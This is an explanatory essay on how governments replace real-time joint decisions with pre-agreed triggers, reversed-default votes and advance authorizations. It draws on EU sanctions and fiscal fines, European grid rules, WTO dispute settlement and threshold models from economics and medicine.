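# Pre-agreed triggers and advance authorizations in place of real-time decisions between governments

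## What does it mean to decide in advance?

Governments that belong to an alliance, a union or a shared project normally decide things together as they come up. Their representatives meet and talk until enough of them agree. To decide in advance is to reach that agreement before the event. The governments settle what will follow if a stated condition comes true, or who may act for all of them without asking again. Such arrangements exist in arms control, trade, banking, disaster finance and the running of power grids. Governments usually make them because some events move too fast for members to meet and then vote or reach consensus.

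Governments can take far longer to agree on a measure than an emergency takes to unfold. On 5 February 2026 the European Commission presented the European Union's twentieth package of sanctions against Russia. Member states adopted it on 23 April, 77 days later. Hungary and Slovakia had blocked it until then in a dispute over an oil pipeline, according to Agence Europe's *EU adopts its twentieth sanctions package*. By contrast, the electricity system of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than half a minute on 28 April 2025. In a timeline by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), generators in southern Spain began dropping off the grid at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:24 the last power lines to France had disconnected.

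These are extreme cases, and nobody needs sanctions within seconds. But no minister could have acted in those 27 seconds, so machines acted under rules the EU had adopted years earlier. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires grid operators to have equipment that automatically cuts off some customers when the frequency of the current falls too far.

### How councils decide, and where the time goes

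The Council of the EU's *Voting system* describes three ways that member governments vote. They use a simple majority mainly for procedural questions. About 80% of the Council's legislative work needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. Matters that governments consider sensitive, such as sanctions, need unanimity, so each state has a veto, but abstaining does not block a decision. Other organizations, such as NATO, work by consensus, which means that members don't vote and a proposal passes if none of them objects.

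Unanimity is slow because any member can hold out for something, which may have little to do with the decision itself. In 2022 Hungary held up a package of EU sanctions on Russia for 26 days, until it won an exemption from the oil embargo (The Parliament Magazine, *Is there any hope for implementing qualified majority voting*). In April 2026 Hungary and Slovakia stopped blocking another package once Russian oil was flowing again through the repaired Druzhba pipeline (Aris 2026, *EU unlocks €90bn Ukraine loan and toughest Russia sanctions yet*). The next package went through faster, in 44 days, but members gave up some of its content to get agreement. Greece held its veto until the others let its ships go on carrying Russian liquefied gas to buyers outside the EU. Bulgaria threatened to veto the whole package unless two names came off the blacklist, and both were removed (Liboreiro and Bertuzzi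 2026, *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia*).

Qualified majority voting solves this less often than one might expect, even though a blocking minority takes at least four states. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (2024), by von Ondarza and Stürzer, covers more than 1,300 public votes in the Council, all of which needed only a qualified majority to pass. In almost 83% of them, no government voted against. Groups of four or more states were hardly ever outvoted. Governments evidently keep negotiating well after they have enough votes, and if they split into several large camps, the talks can still stall permanently.

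Ordinary EU laws take a long time to pass. *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, 2025) followed 968 proposals and found an average of 586 days between the Commission's adoption of a proposal and the final signature. Qualified majority was the rule for 91% of the Council decisions in the same dataset. The voting rule doesn't account for all 586 days, because most of this legislation was not urgent and the European Parliament also had to agree. Proposals that needed a second reading took 1,055 days, compared with 502 for the rest.

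When members agree, the formal step is short. NATO's consensus rule allowed it to invoke its mutual-defence clause within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the same rule produced a stand-off of several days in 2003 over plans to defend Türkiye (Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI, memo, 2024). The EU's twentieth package shows this even more clearly. Bargaining took up nearly all of the 77 days, and once the vetoes ended, ambassadors gave governments up to 24 hours to object in writing.

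This is also the best argument against expecting much from clever procedure. The FOI memo quotes two NATO experts who attribute the alliance's slowness mainly to political disagreement and underinvestment, and only secondarily to how it makes decisions. If they are right, governments still have to overcome the same disagreement to reach an advance agreement, only sooner. The grid rules support this view. ENTSO-E's *Network Code on Emergency and Restoration* (2015) records that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, received its mandate to draft the rules on 1 April 2014. The European Commission adopted the result on 24 November 2017. A response that has to work in seconds therefore took more than three and a half years of drafting and consultation, which took place outside an emergency.

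### The parts of a trigger clause

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, whose fulfilment sets off an agreed action. Suppose that three countries share a river and jointly own a dam on it. Their treaty might contain the following clause, which is invented:

> If the water behind the dam reaches 180 metres above sea level and stays there for 30 minutes, and the duty engineer confirms the reading, the flood gates open halfway. The three governments, acting together, may order the gates closed at any time. Otherwise the gates close when the water has stood below 176 metres for 24 hours. This clause lapses after five years unless the three governments renew it.

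It has seven parts, and negotiators can get any of them wrong.

The *indicator* is the quantity or event that somebody monitors, in this case the water level. It stands in for the governments' real concern, preventing a dam failure. Water level is easy to measure and usually a good guide, but a crack in the wall with the water at 150 metres would not trigger anything. The Iberian blackout was a failure of roughly this type. The automatic disconnection scheme responds to frequency, and it activated in both countries, but ENTSO-E (2026) found that it could not stop the collapse because the underlying problem was excessive voltage.

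The *threshold* is the value at which the trigger fires, here 180 metres, sustained for half an hour so that a wave or a faulty gauge does not open the gates. If the negotiators set it too low, there will be false alarms, in which the gates open for storms that would have passed harmlessly and farmers downstream lose their fields. A threshold set too high causes missed alarms, where the trigger does not fire despite real danger. For the grid, the European Commission's draft *Annex to the Commission Regulation* (2016) put the first step for continental Europe at 49 hertz (normally 50), at which point operators disconnect 5% of the load.

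The *certifier* is the person or device that declares that the threshold has been reached. Here it is the duty engineer. On the grid, a relay takes the measurement and throws the switch without human involvement. The engineer has little room to dispute a gauge reading. If the treaty had said "dangerously high" instead of giving a number, the engineer would be making the decision that the governments thought they had already made, possibly under pressure from ministers. It would then matter a good deal who employs the engineer, because the employer could influence the decision.

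The *action* is what happens once the trigger is met. A crew can carry out an instruction such as "the gates open halfway" at three in the morning without calling anyone. If the clause instead reads "the parties shall take appropriate measures," the council has to meet again to decide what those measures are.

The *override* is the power to cancel or suspend the action, and its effect depends mostly on how many members must agree to use it. If any one of the three governments could shut the gates, each would again have a veto. If nobody could, and the number were badly chosen, the valley would flood every spring. The EU used an override in July 2026, when it suspended for a year the agreed adjustments to its price cap on Russian oil. The suspension was meant to keep Russia from profiting from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Commission's press release, which 1848's *EU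 adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* reproduces. The designers of the adjustments had presumably not planned for such a closure.

The *release condition* is what somebody must show or decide before things go back to normal. In the dam clause it is a measurement. The governments set it four metres below the threshold because, if both were the same number, the gates might open and shut all day. They could instead have required a vote to close the gates, but then a single government that wanted them open could keep them open indefinitely.

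The last element is the *expiry date*. Five years is long enough to learn whether 180 metres was a sensible figure, and having to renew makes the governments review it. But where renewal requires unanimity, every expiry date is another chance to veto. EU leaders have usually renewed the Russia sanctions every six months. In June 2026 they renewed them for a full year for the first time, as RBC-Ukraine's *EU extends Russia sanctions for full year in unprecedented move* (2026) reported, which halves the number of chances to veto.

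### Four arrangements and how much discretion they leave

The dam clause is an *automatic trigger*. Once the engineer confirms the level, no further decision is needed unless all three governments want to stop it.

Under a *reversed default*, the measure takes effect unless the council votes to stop it. The treaty might require the engineer to notify the three governments at 180 metres and the gates to open six hours later unless two of the three vote against. The council keeps its discretion, but if it does nothing, the gates now open instead of staying closed. The EU's 24-hour written procedure of April 2026 looks similar, but a single objection would have stopped the sanctions, so the veto remained intact.

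An *advance authorization* gives a named person or body permission to act, with some discretion, if a stated situation arises. For example, "The chief engineer may open the gates when flooding threatens the dam." This covers a cracked wall, which the automatic trigger misses, but the governments must accept the chief engineer's judgement, including a decision to wait.

The weakest form is the *contingency plan that still needs a vote*. The engineers have worked out which gates to open and how far, and the crews have rehearsed it, but the gates stay shut until the council approves. The council keeps all its discretion. Governments like such plans for that reason, and it is easy to mistake one for a commitment.

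How much time each arrangement saves depends on how long each of four stages takes. Detection lasts from the start of the danger until somebody or something notices it. Certification lasts until an authorized person declares that the condition holds. Negotiation lasts until the governments agree on a response, and execution lasts until the response is complete. Together, the four stages must take less time than the event allows.

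Suppose that in a bad storm the water takes 20 hours to rise from 180 metres to the top of the dam wall. Ministers need ten days to agree if they start from nothing, and two days if they already have a finished plan.

| Arrangement | Detection (hours) | Certification (hours) | Negotiation (hours) | Execution (hours) | Total (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary council decision | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 | 2 | 243 |
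| Contingency plan that needs a vote | 0.5 | 0.5 | 48 | 2 | 51 |
| Reversed default, six hours to object | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Advance authorization | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Automatic trigger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last three take effect before the flood arrives. If the river took a week to rise, the contingency plan would work just as well, and the governments would have given up nothing to adopt it.

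Almost all of the time saved is in negotiation. The automatic trigger and the advance authorization remove negotiation from the emergency, and the reversed default limits it to a fixed waiting period. The contingency plan shortens it but sets no limit, since a government that wants something can still hold out for it. All four still require certification. This takes almost no time if the gauge operates the gates directly, but longer under an advance authorization, because the chief engineer has to assess the situation as well as read a number (hence the two hours). None of the four directly shortens execution, although people who know beforehand what they will have to do can train and keep the machinery greased.

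None of the four directly improves detection. If the gauge is broken or measures the wrong thing, even the fastest clause will not take effect.

### Frontier models and joint projects

Governments may want to decide in advance about some events involving artificial intelligence. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level yet built. It is produced by a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months. A joint international AI project would be an organization through which several governments build such models together, under their own council. No such project was in operation in early December 2026. Commercial companies build the frontier models, and the leaders are almost all in the United States and China, as SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*, an announcement by Germany's innovation agency, points out. The closest to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative,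 which seven EU states launched with the Commission on 2 December 2026 to pool public computing power and private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Its backers had first planned to launch in late March, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. Work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

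## When is a fixed trigger better than a fresh decision?

One reason to settle a response in advance is speed. Another is that ministers may know today what they ought to do in an emergency, yet have good reasons to do something else when it comes. This would be true even if they could meet and vote within a minute. The drawback of a fixed trigger is that people deciding during the emergency usually know more than those who drafted it. Economists and strategists have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, mostly while working on other problems.

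### Promises that nobody will want to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the government ought to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never do so, people expect it to give in, so they build houses and the government then protects them.

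In an invented example, a house on the flood plain is worth 3 to its owner, a levee costs the public 5, and a flood would do 8 of damage. Once the house is there, the government is right to spend 5 to prevent 8 of damage. The owner expects this, so he builds and gains 3, leaving society 2 worse off than if the land had stayed empty. If the government had been unable to build levees, the owner would have faced a net loss of 5 and gone elsewhere.

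Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the government chooses the best available action at each step, and they use a two-period model to explain why such a policy falls short. A government that decides afresh in the second period treats what people did in the first as fixed. The best overall plan also accounts for how people's expectations about the second period affected what they did in the first. The two policies coincide only if the later policy has no influence on earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour makes no difference to welfare. The case against discretion therefore holds even if policymakers are not "stupid or evil" and everyone agrees on the goal.

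They also simulated governments that kept revising a tax credit for investment as firms adapted to it. In one run, the first two revisions helped, but results deteriorated after the third, and the economy ended up doing worse than if the government had never changed the credit.

This argument applies only to people who can anticipate how the council will respond. A member state considering whether to break a treaty, or a company deciding how close to go to a limit, will count on being forgiven if the council is free to forgive them afterwards. Floods and storms don't respond to expectations, so speed is the only reason to use a trigger for them.

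Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and suggest that new rules take effect only after two years. But they would allow quicker changes in emergencies. That is a large exception for pre-agreed triggers, because whoever can declare an emergency gets the discretion back.

### When a commitment misfires

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. A seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains bargaining power by giving up the ability to concede. A trigger works the same way on a government considering breaking a treaty, because the government has little reason to lobby a council that cannot easily intervene.

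But the seller may have made a similar commitment not to accept less than $19,000. If each mails their commitment before receiving the other's, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one. Two governments with automatic countermeasures against each other could likewise be locked into an outcome that is worse for both.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes other ways a threat can go wrong. The other side may not have heard it, may be unable to comply, or may want something the threatener never imagined. A threat can also be carried out by accident against someone who complied, as when a guard dog bites a passer-by.

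The remedy is to threaten no more than necessary. If an offender would lose X times as much from the punishment as it would gain from the offence, a threat to punish with any probability above 1/(1 + X) is enough to deter. If X is 4, that is 20%. Reducing the size of the punishment works in much the same way as reducing its probability. Anything beyond the minimum adds no deterrence in this model and makes each misfire more damaging. The model assumes that large and small threats are equally likely to fail, which Schelling admits is somewhat special. Still, it gives negotiators a reason to attach the mildest action that will work to a trigger.

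### What to write down and what to leave open

No treaty specifies the right action for every situation, although in principle one could. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) attributes this to the cost of describing situations and behaviour. Contracts end up incomplete in two ways, either of which can be sensible. They can leave *discretion*, by not specifying behaviour in enough detail, or they can be *rigid*, with obligations that depend too little on circumstances. For example, "The parties shall take appropriate measures" leaves discretion, while "The gates open halfway at 180 metres" is rigid because it applies in every season, even if people are camping downstream.

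Putting more effort into drafting helps only up to a point. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* describes a finding by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry that if foreseeing and describing cases has any cost, the best contract covers a finite number of them and permits many actions within each. The cost of proving a breach afterwards does not have this effect, however large it is.

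An extra clause can even do harm. According to *More is Less*, a contract that covers an event leaves less to argue about if that event happens, but the agreed outcome also becomes a reference point in other cases, which can make them harder to renegotiate. For example, if the treaty calls for opening the gates halfway when the water reaches 180 metres, a government with farms downstream may insist on opening them no further than that if the wall cracks when the water is at 150 metres.

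If a clause is vague, governments will have to argue later about what it means. Giovanni Maggi wrote in the NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2011) that most disputes at the World Trade Organization concern vague provisions or matters the agreement doesn't cover. Precision is most valuable in clauses that must be applied quickly, because a dam crew doesn't have the time that trade lawyers have to settle such questions.

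### Why an exit should cost something

An escape clause lets a state suspend a promise without breaking the treaty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a model to explain why almost every trade agreement has one. Two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, unpredictable political pressure determines how much each would gain by raising them. A government can comply, cheat, or raise its barriers openly and accept a penalty. If it cheats, the other side never cooperates again.

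Suppose, again with invented numbers, that future cooperation is worth 40 to each government and the penalty for escaping is 10. A government that would gain 5 by raising its barriers complies. One that would gain 25, or even 60, accepts the penalty and returns to the agreement in the next period. If the penalty were 60, a government with 50 to gain would do better to cheat and lose the 40. If the penalty were 1, governments would escape constantly and the agreement would achieve little. Rosendorff and Milner use the term "rules with costly discretion" for an agreement whose penalty falls between these extremes.

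A state accepts the penalty voluntarily and in public because its reputation is worth more to it, so nobody has to enforce the penalty. The institution only has to verify that the state has accepted it and inform the other states. An escape clause can also make the original agreement easier to reach, because governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer, and an exit lowers the stakes.

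The evidence is suggestive at best, and Rosendorff and Milner left a proper test of their theory to others. States that use the main trade escape clause must compensate the exporters they hurt or face equivalent retaliation. Antidumping complaints require no compensation, and states used them more than two thousand times between 1970 and 2001. This suggests that if a government can exempt itself from a triggered halt without giving anything up, it will do so whenever the halt hurts.

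### How likely must the danger be?

Suppose the governments can halt an activity that may be dangerous. A needless halt costs C. A missed danger costs L, meaning the loss that a halt would have prevented, minus the cost of halting. If the probability of danger is p, the expected cost of halting is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of carrying on is pL. Halting is cheaper when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

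p > C / (C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 50, the bar is 1/51, or about 2%. The governments should halt when the probability is just above that bar, even though nearly all such halts will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Schelling used the same rule, stated as odds, for a country deciding whether to strike before its enemy does. Pauker and Kassirer derived a version that tells doctors when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out and extends their version, but notes that doctors have not widely adopted it because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. Doctors still weigh the same two errors intuitively. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that a doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly,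 but will want near certainty before starting toxic chemotherapy. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two errors. In an example from *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats at a 5% risk is in effect counting an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Governments that choose a threshold are also choosing such a ratio, whether or not they have discussed it.

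In practice, governments will have an alarm and need to know how likely it is to be real. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, and 2% of cases are dangerous. Out of 10,000 cases, 200 are dangerous, and the detector catches 180 of them. It also goes off in 490 of the 9,800 safe cases, so only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, are real. When the detector stays silent, the probability of danger is 0.21%.

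| Cost of a needless action (C) | Loss from a missed danger (L) | Bar | After an alarm (27%) | After silence (0.21%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 2% | Act | Carry on |
| 10 | 50 | 17% | Act | Carry on |
| 40 | 50 | 44% | Carry on | Carry on |
| 1 | 500 | 0.20% | Act | Act, just |

In the first row, halting at every alarm leads to losses of 1,490 over the 10,000 cases, 490 from needless halts and 1,000 from the 20 missed dangers. Never halting would lead to losses of 10,000, and always halting 9,800. A fairly poor detector is therefore very useful if halting does little harm and is easy to reverse.

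For a drastic action, with C at 40, acting on every alarm leads to a total loss of 20,600, about twice the loss from doing nothing. With this detector, acting on an alarm makes sense only if C is below about 37% of L. But if a second detector of the same quality also goes off, the probability of danger rises to 87%, which would justify the drastic action as well. The governments could let the first alarm trigger a short pause and use the pause to run the second test. The two detectors have to err independently, because a second detector with the same fault would repeat the first one's errors.

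### What delay changes

If waiting makes a missed danger worse, L rises and the bar falls. The bar is 1% at L = 100. At L = 500, in the last row of the table, it is so low that the governments should halt even when the detector is silent, so the detector is not good enough for that danger.

When a danger may begin at any moment, somebody has to watch the indicator continuously. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews a result by Shiryaev on how to minimize the probability of a false alarm plus a penalty for each unit of delay. If the danger has the same chance of starting at every step, given that it hasn't started yet, the best policy is to use each new reading to update the probability that it has begun, and to sound the alarm when that probability passes a fixed threshold. A threshold of 95% is enough to keep the chance of a false alarm under 5%, but the alarm will come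 later than with a lower threshold.

A council that never makes a mistake can still do worse than a trigger if it takes too long to decide. In the first row of the table, the trigger's total loss is 1,490, and the 200 real dangers would do 10,000 of damage if nobody stopped them. The council therefore does better only if less than 15% of the damage happens while it deliberates. The river governments in the dam example needed ten days to agree without a plan and two days with a finished one. If damage builds up evenly over 20 days, 10% of it happens during two days of talks and half during ten, so the council should decide if it has a finished plan, and the trigger should be used if it doesn't. If the damage takes only five days, the trigger does better in both cases. For the drastic action with C = 40, this perfect council does better than the trigger even if it acts after all the damage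 is done.

### Where the formula stops helping

Governments can accept the same trigger even if they disagree about C and L, as they will. A halt may cost the member that has invested most ten times as much as it costs another member. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this kind of difference between patients. Somebody who minds the harm of a treatment twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting it. Members with bars of 2% and 17% can both accept a halt at an alarm that implies a 27% probability. Only a member whose bar is above 27% has reason to refuse.

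People may also ignore the alarm. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a probability that people who receive a warning will act on it. If protection costs 1, the loss it prevents is 50, and an alarm means a 27% chance of that loss, then acting on only half the alarms raises the expected cost per alarm from 1 to about 7. A trigger that acts by itself avoids this, unless its false alarms annoy the members so much that they switch it off.

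The calculation also assumes that the detector's error rates stay constant. But people whose work would stop at a threshold have a reason to keep the indicator just below it. If they do, the chance of a real problem when the detector is silent is higher than 0.21%.

Finally, nobody can put a probability on a danger that nobody has thought of, however well C and L are chosen. For cases like the cracked dam wall, governments need an advance authorization.

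## How can a council act by failing to object?

Under a reversed default, a measure goes ahead unless its opponents find enough votes to stop it. The two main versions are *negative consensus*, in which every member must agree to stop the measure, and *reverse qualified majority*, in which a specified large majority can stop it. If the dam treaty used negative consensus, the gates would open unless all three governments voted to keep them shut, including the one with most to lose if the dam broke.

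The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used negative consensus since 1995 to enforce rulings in trade disputes, and the snapback of suspended sanctions rests on a similar idea. The WTO's procedure worked for more than two decades before one member found a way around it. The European Union adopted a reverse qualified majority in 2011 for fining euro countries that run excessive deficits, but it had imposed no such fine ten years later.

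### Rulings that the loser cannot block

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, governments handled disputes by ordinary consensus. A government with a complaint asked for a panel of experts to judge it. The members, including the accused government, had to agree to set up the panel, adopt its report and approve the winner's request to retaliate, so the accused government could block any of these steps. Losing governments often chose to let reports through anyway.

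The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* keeps consensus as the general rule for decisions by the Dispute Settlement Body, a council in which all WTO members sit. It reverses the rule for the four decisions that a losing government would most want to block, so that these pass unless there is a consensus against them.

| Decision | Article | When it takes effect | What can stop it |
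| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up a panel | 6.1 | At the latest, at the meeting after the one where the request first appears | Consensus against |
| Adopt a panel's report | 16.4 | Within 60 days of circulation | Consensus against, or an appeal |
| Adopt an appeal ruling | 17.14 | Within 30 days of circulation | Consensus against |
| Authorize retaliation | 22.6 | Within 30 days after the time for compliance runs out | Consensus against; a dispute over the amount goes to arbitration first |
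| Appoint appeal judges | 2.4 and 17.2 | When the members agree | An objection from any member |

A case that Brazil has brought against the United States is now at the first of these steps. On 24 November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on additional American duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States blocked the request that day by objecting. If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it, so an objection delays the panel by a few weeks. The EU also objected in July to a Russian request concerning the EU's carbon border charge, according to the European Union's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

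The panel then has at most nine months to circulate its report. Members get at least 20 days to read it, and they adopt it within 60 days unless somebody appeals. An appeal should take 60 days and may not take more than 90. If the losing government has to change a law, it gets a reasonable period, which arbitrators should normally keep under 15 months. After that the winner may ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators settle it, and there is no second arbitration.

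Blocking any of this would take a consensus that includes the winner, so the council's approval is automatic in practice. Negative consensus removed the veto, but the procedure is still slow because judging and compliance take time. Two months of consultations, a year for the panel and appeal, 15 months to comply and one more month for the authorization add up to two and a half years. The parties can also agree to extend the deadlines. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026, and at the request of both countries the members have put off considering it until 17 December, well past the 60-day deadline.

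### The appointments that still needed everyone

The system broke down over the last row of the table, appointments to the Appellate Body, which is the WTO's appeal court. The court has seven seats, and three of its members hear each case. Members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. WTO members "shall" fill vacancies as they arise, but nothing happens by default if they don't. Appointments need ordinary consensus, so one government can block them all.

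The United States did so, and the judges' terms ran out until only one judge was left in December 2019. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five American complaints: that the judges ignored the 90-day deadline, stayed on cases after their terms ended, offered opinions on issues they did not need to decide, reviewed members' domestic law and claimed that their reports set precedents. At the November 2026 meeting, the United States cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of what it considers such breaches.

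*Arrested norm development* (Lamp 2025) connects the backlash to an imbalance in the WTO. Members largely failed to negotiate new rules while the dispute system was extremely active, which created the impression that judges were making most of the law. Negative consensus probably made the imbalance worse, because a ruling took effect unless every member opposed it, while changing the underlying rule in practice required every member's agreement. A government that thought the judges had misread the treaty could neither stop the ruling nor correct the text, and the only decision it could still block was the appointment of judges.

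The document already solves this staffing problem for other positions. If the parties to a dispute cannot agree on panel members within 20 days, either party can have the WTO's Director-General choose the members. The Director-General can also appoint the arbitrators who set the deadline for compliance or the amount of retaliation. A similar fallback for appeal judges would have kept the court open, though the United States might then have started ignoring its rulings.

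### Appeals into the void

Under Article 16.4, once a party appeals a panel report, the members may not consider the report for adoption until the appeal is complete. With no judges to hear it, the appeal is never completed. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and it gives the losing government back the veto it had under GATT.

The United States has also used it. On 30 January 2026, a panel ruled that bonus tax credits for domestic content in the American Inflation Reduction Act broke three WTO agreements (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). Washington appealed the ruling and, on 24 February, blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

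Other members have built a substitute that needs no decision by the council. Article 25 allows any two governments to agree on arbitration, provided they notify the rest. They must accept the award, and the ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation apply to it, including the negative consensus in Article 22.6. In 2020 a group of members used this article to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which arbitrators picked at random from a pool of ten hear appeals. By September 2026 it had 62 members, which accounted for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The United States has not joined.

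Few cases have reached an arbitrated appeal. *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, which covers 2020 to 2022, describes two, one about frozen fries in Colombia and one about medicines in Turkey. In two other disputes, the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal, but neither side appealed. A losing government has less reason to appeal when an appeal leads to a binding ruling instead of an indefinite delay.

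Governments still bring cases, and filings rose somewhat in 2025 despite the crisis, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). The appeal court is no closer to reopening. In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that an earlier meeting of the council also ended without a decision on reform. Members have discussed making panel reports final. That would stop governments from blocking rulings by appealing to a court that cannot hear them, but nobody could then correct a panel's legal mistakes.

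### Fines that only a large majority can stop

EU countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product and their debt below 60%. Until 2011, ministers had to vote in favour of any penalty, and they were judging colleagues whose leniency they might need later. In November 2003 they suspended the procedures against Germany and France instead of enforcing the rules. *Solving the Enforcement Dilemma of the EU Fiscal Rules* (Dermine and Larch, 2023) describes this decision as the first major blow to the system's credibility.

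The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) changed the Council's vote on penalties for euro countries from a vote to approve them to a vote to reject them. Once the Council decides that a country has not taken effective action to correct its deficit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has 20 days in which it must recommend a fine of 0.2% of the country's GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days of the recommendation. The Commission may recommend reducing or cancelling the fine if the country asks within ten days, or on its own initiative in exceptional economic circumstances. Two milder penalties, an interest-bearing deposit and a deposit without interest, work in the same way at earlier stages.

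The regulation reverses only the vote on the penalty. The Council still decides separately whether a country has failed to act. In a 2012 treaty, however, euro governments promised to support the Commission in deficit cases unless a qualified majority of them opposes it.

The size of that majority depends on which part of Article 238(3) of the EU's founding treaty applies. Point (a) requires 55% of the participating states, with 65% of their population. Point (b), which covers decisions that do not rest on a formal Commission proposal, requires 72% of the states and the same share of the population. The 2011 regulation refers to point (b). Only euro countries vote, except the one facing the fine. There have been 21 euro countries since Bulgaria joined in January 2026, which leaves 20 voters. Since 72% of 20 is 14.4, it takes 15 governments to reject a fine, compared with 11 under point (a).

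Six governments can therefore keep a fine in place by abstaining or staying silent. Fewer are needed if their countries are large. If the fine were for Italy, the other 20 countries would have about 299 million inhabitants, and the fine would stand if governments representing more than 35% of those people declined to reject it. Germany, the Netherlands and Austria have about 37% between them. Germany and France have just over half, and they could uphold the fine alone because the four-state minimum for blocking ordinary EU laws does not apply here.

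Fines have been rare, even though the voting rule makes them hard to block. The Council fined Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018 under this regulation, but both fines were for misreported statistics, and Article 8 requires an ordinary vote in favour for those.

### Where the fines disappeared

In *Avoiding the Inappropriate*, Sacher (2021) used documents, news reports and 22 interviews with officials to work out why the Commission had never proposed to collect a deficit fine. The deficit procedures ended at different stages.

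In 2015 the Commission spared France before the Council could make a finding against it. The Commission had two measures of French budgetary effort. One indicated that France had done what the Council recommended, and the other showed a shortfall of 0.2% of GDP. The Commission concluded that the information "does not allow to conclude that the recommended effort has not been delivered". About half a dozen commissioners wanted to find against France, but Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, sided with those who did not, and France got two more years. When reporters asked why France had escaped, Juncker answered "because it is France", possibly as a joke.

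In 2013 the Council formally found that Belgium had failed to act. Belgium would have missed its target even without the rescue of the bank Dexia, which cost 0.8% of GDP. The regulation then obliged the Commission to make a recommendation, but it made none. The commissioner responsible, Olli Rehn, argued that a fine would punish Belgium for 2010 and 2011, before the regulation came into force in December 2011. Sacher's interviewees also mentioned the risk that Belgium would refuse to pay or go to court, and the lenient treatment that France was about to receive.

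Spain and Portugal came closest to being fined, in 2016. The Council confirmed that both had failed to act, and this time the Commission did send it a recommendation, which was to cancel the fines. Both governments had asked for this, and officials thought that fining countries just emerging from a severe crisis would be hard to explain and could make matters worse. Ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend the recommendation. The reversed default makes any Commission recommendation hard to overturn, including one to cancel a fine.

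### Did power move to the Commission?

On paper, the reform strengthened the Commission at the Council's expense. Sacher cites Seikel and several other scholars who hold this view because ministers now find it much harder to overturn the Commission's recommendations. Dermine and Larch likewise call the Commission the dominant actor. The Spanish and Portuguese case fits this view, since the Commission in effect decided the outcome.

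Another way to describe the change is that the discretion to be lenient moved from governments at the end of the process to the Commission at the start. The cases support this description better. If the Commission had gained power and wanted to use it, there would have been fines, or at least attempts by the Council to stop them. The Commission also seems to have considered ministers' wishes before making its recommendation, so ministers could influence the result without voting. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner in charge in 2016, cited a broad European consensus for cancelling the fines and did not want to provoke unnecessary divisions.

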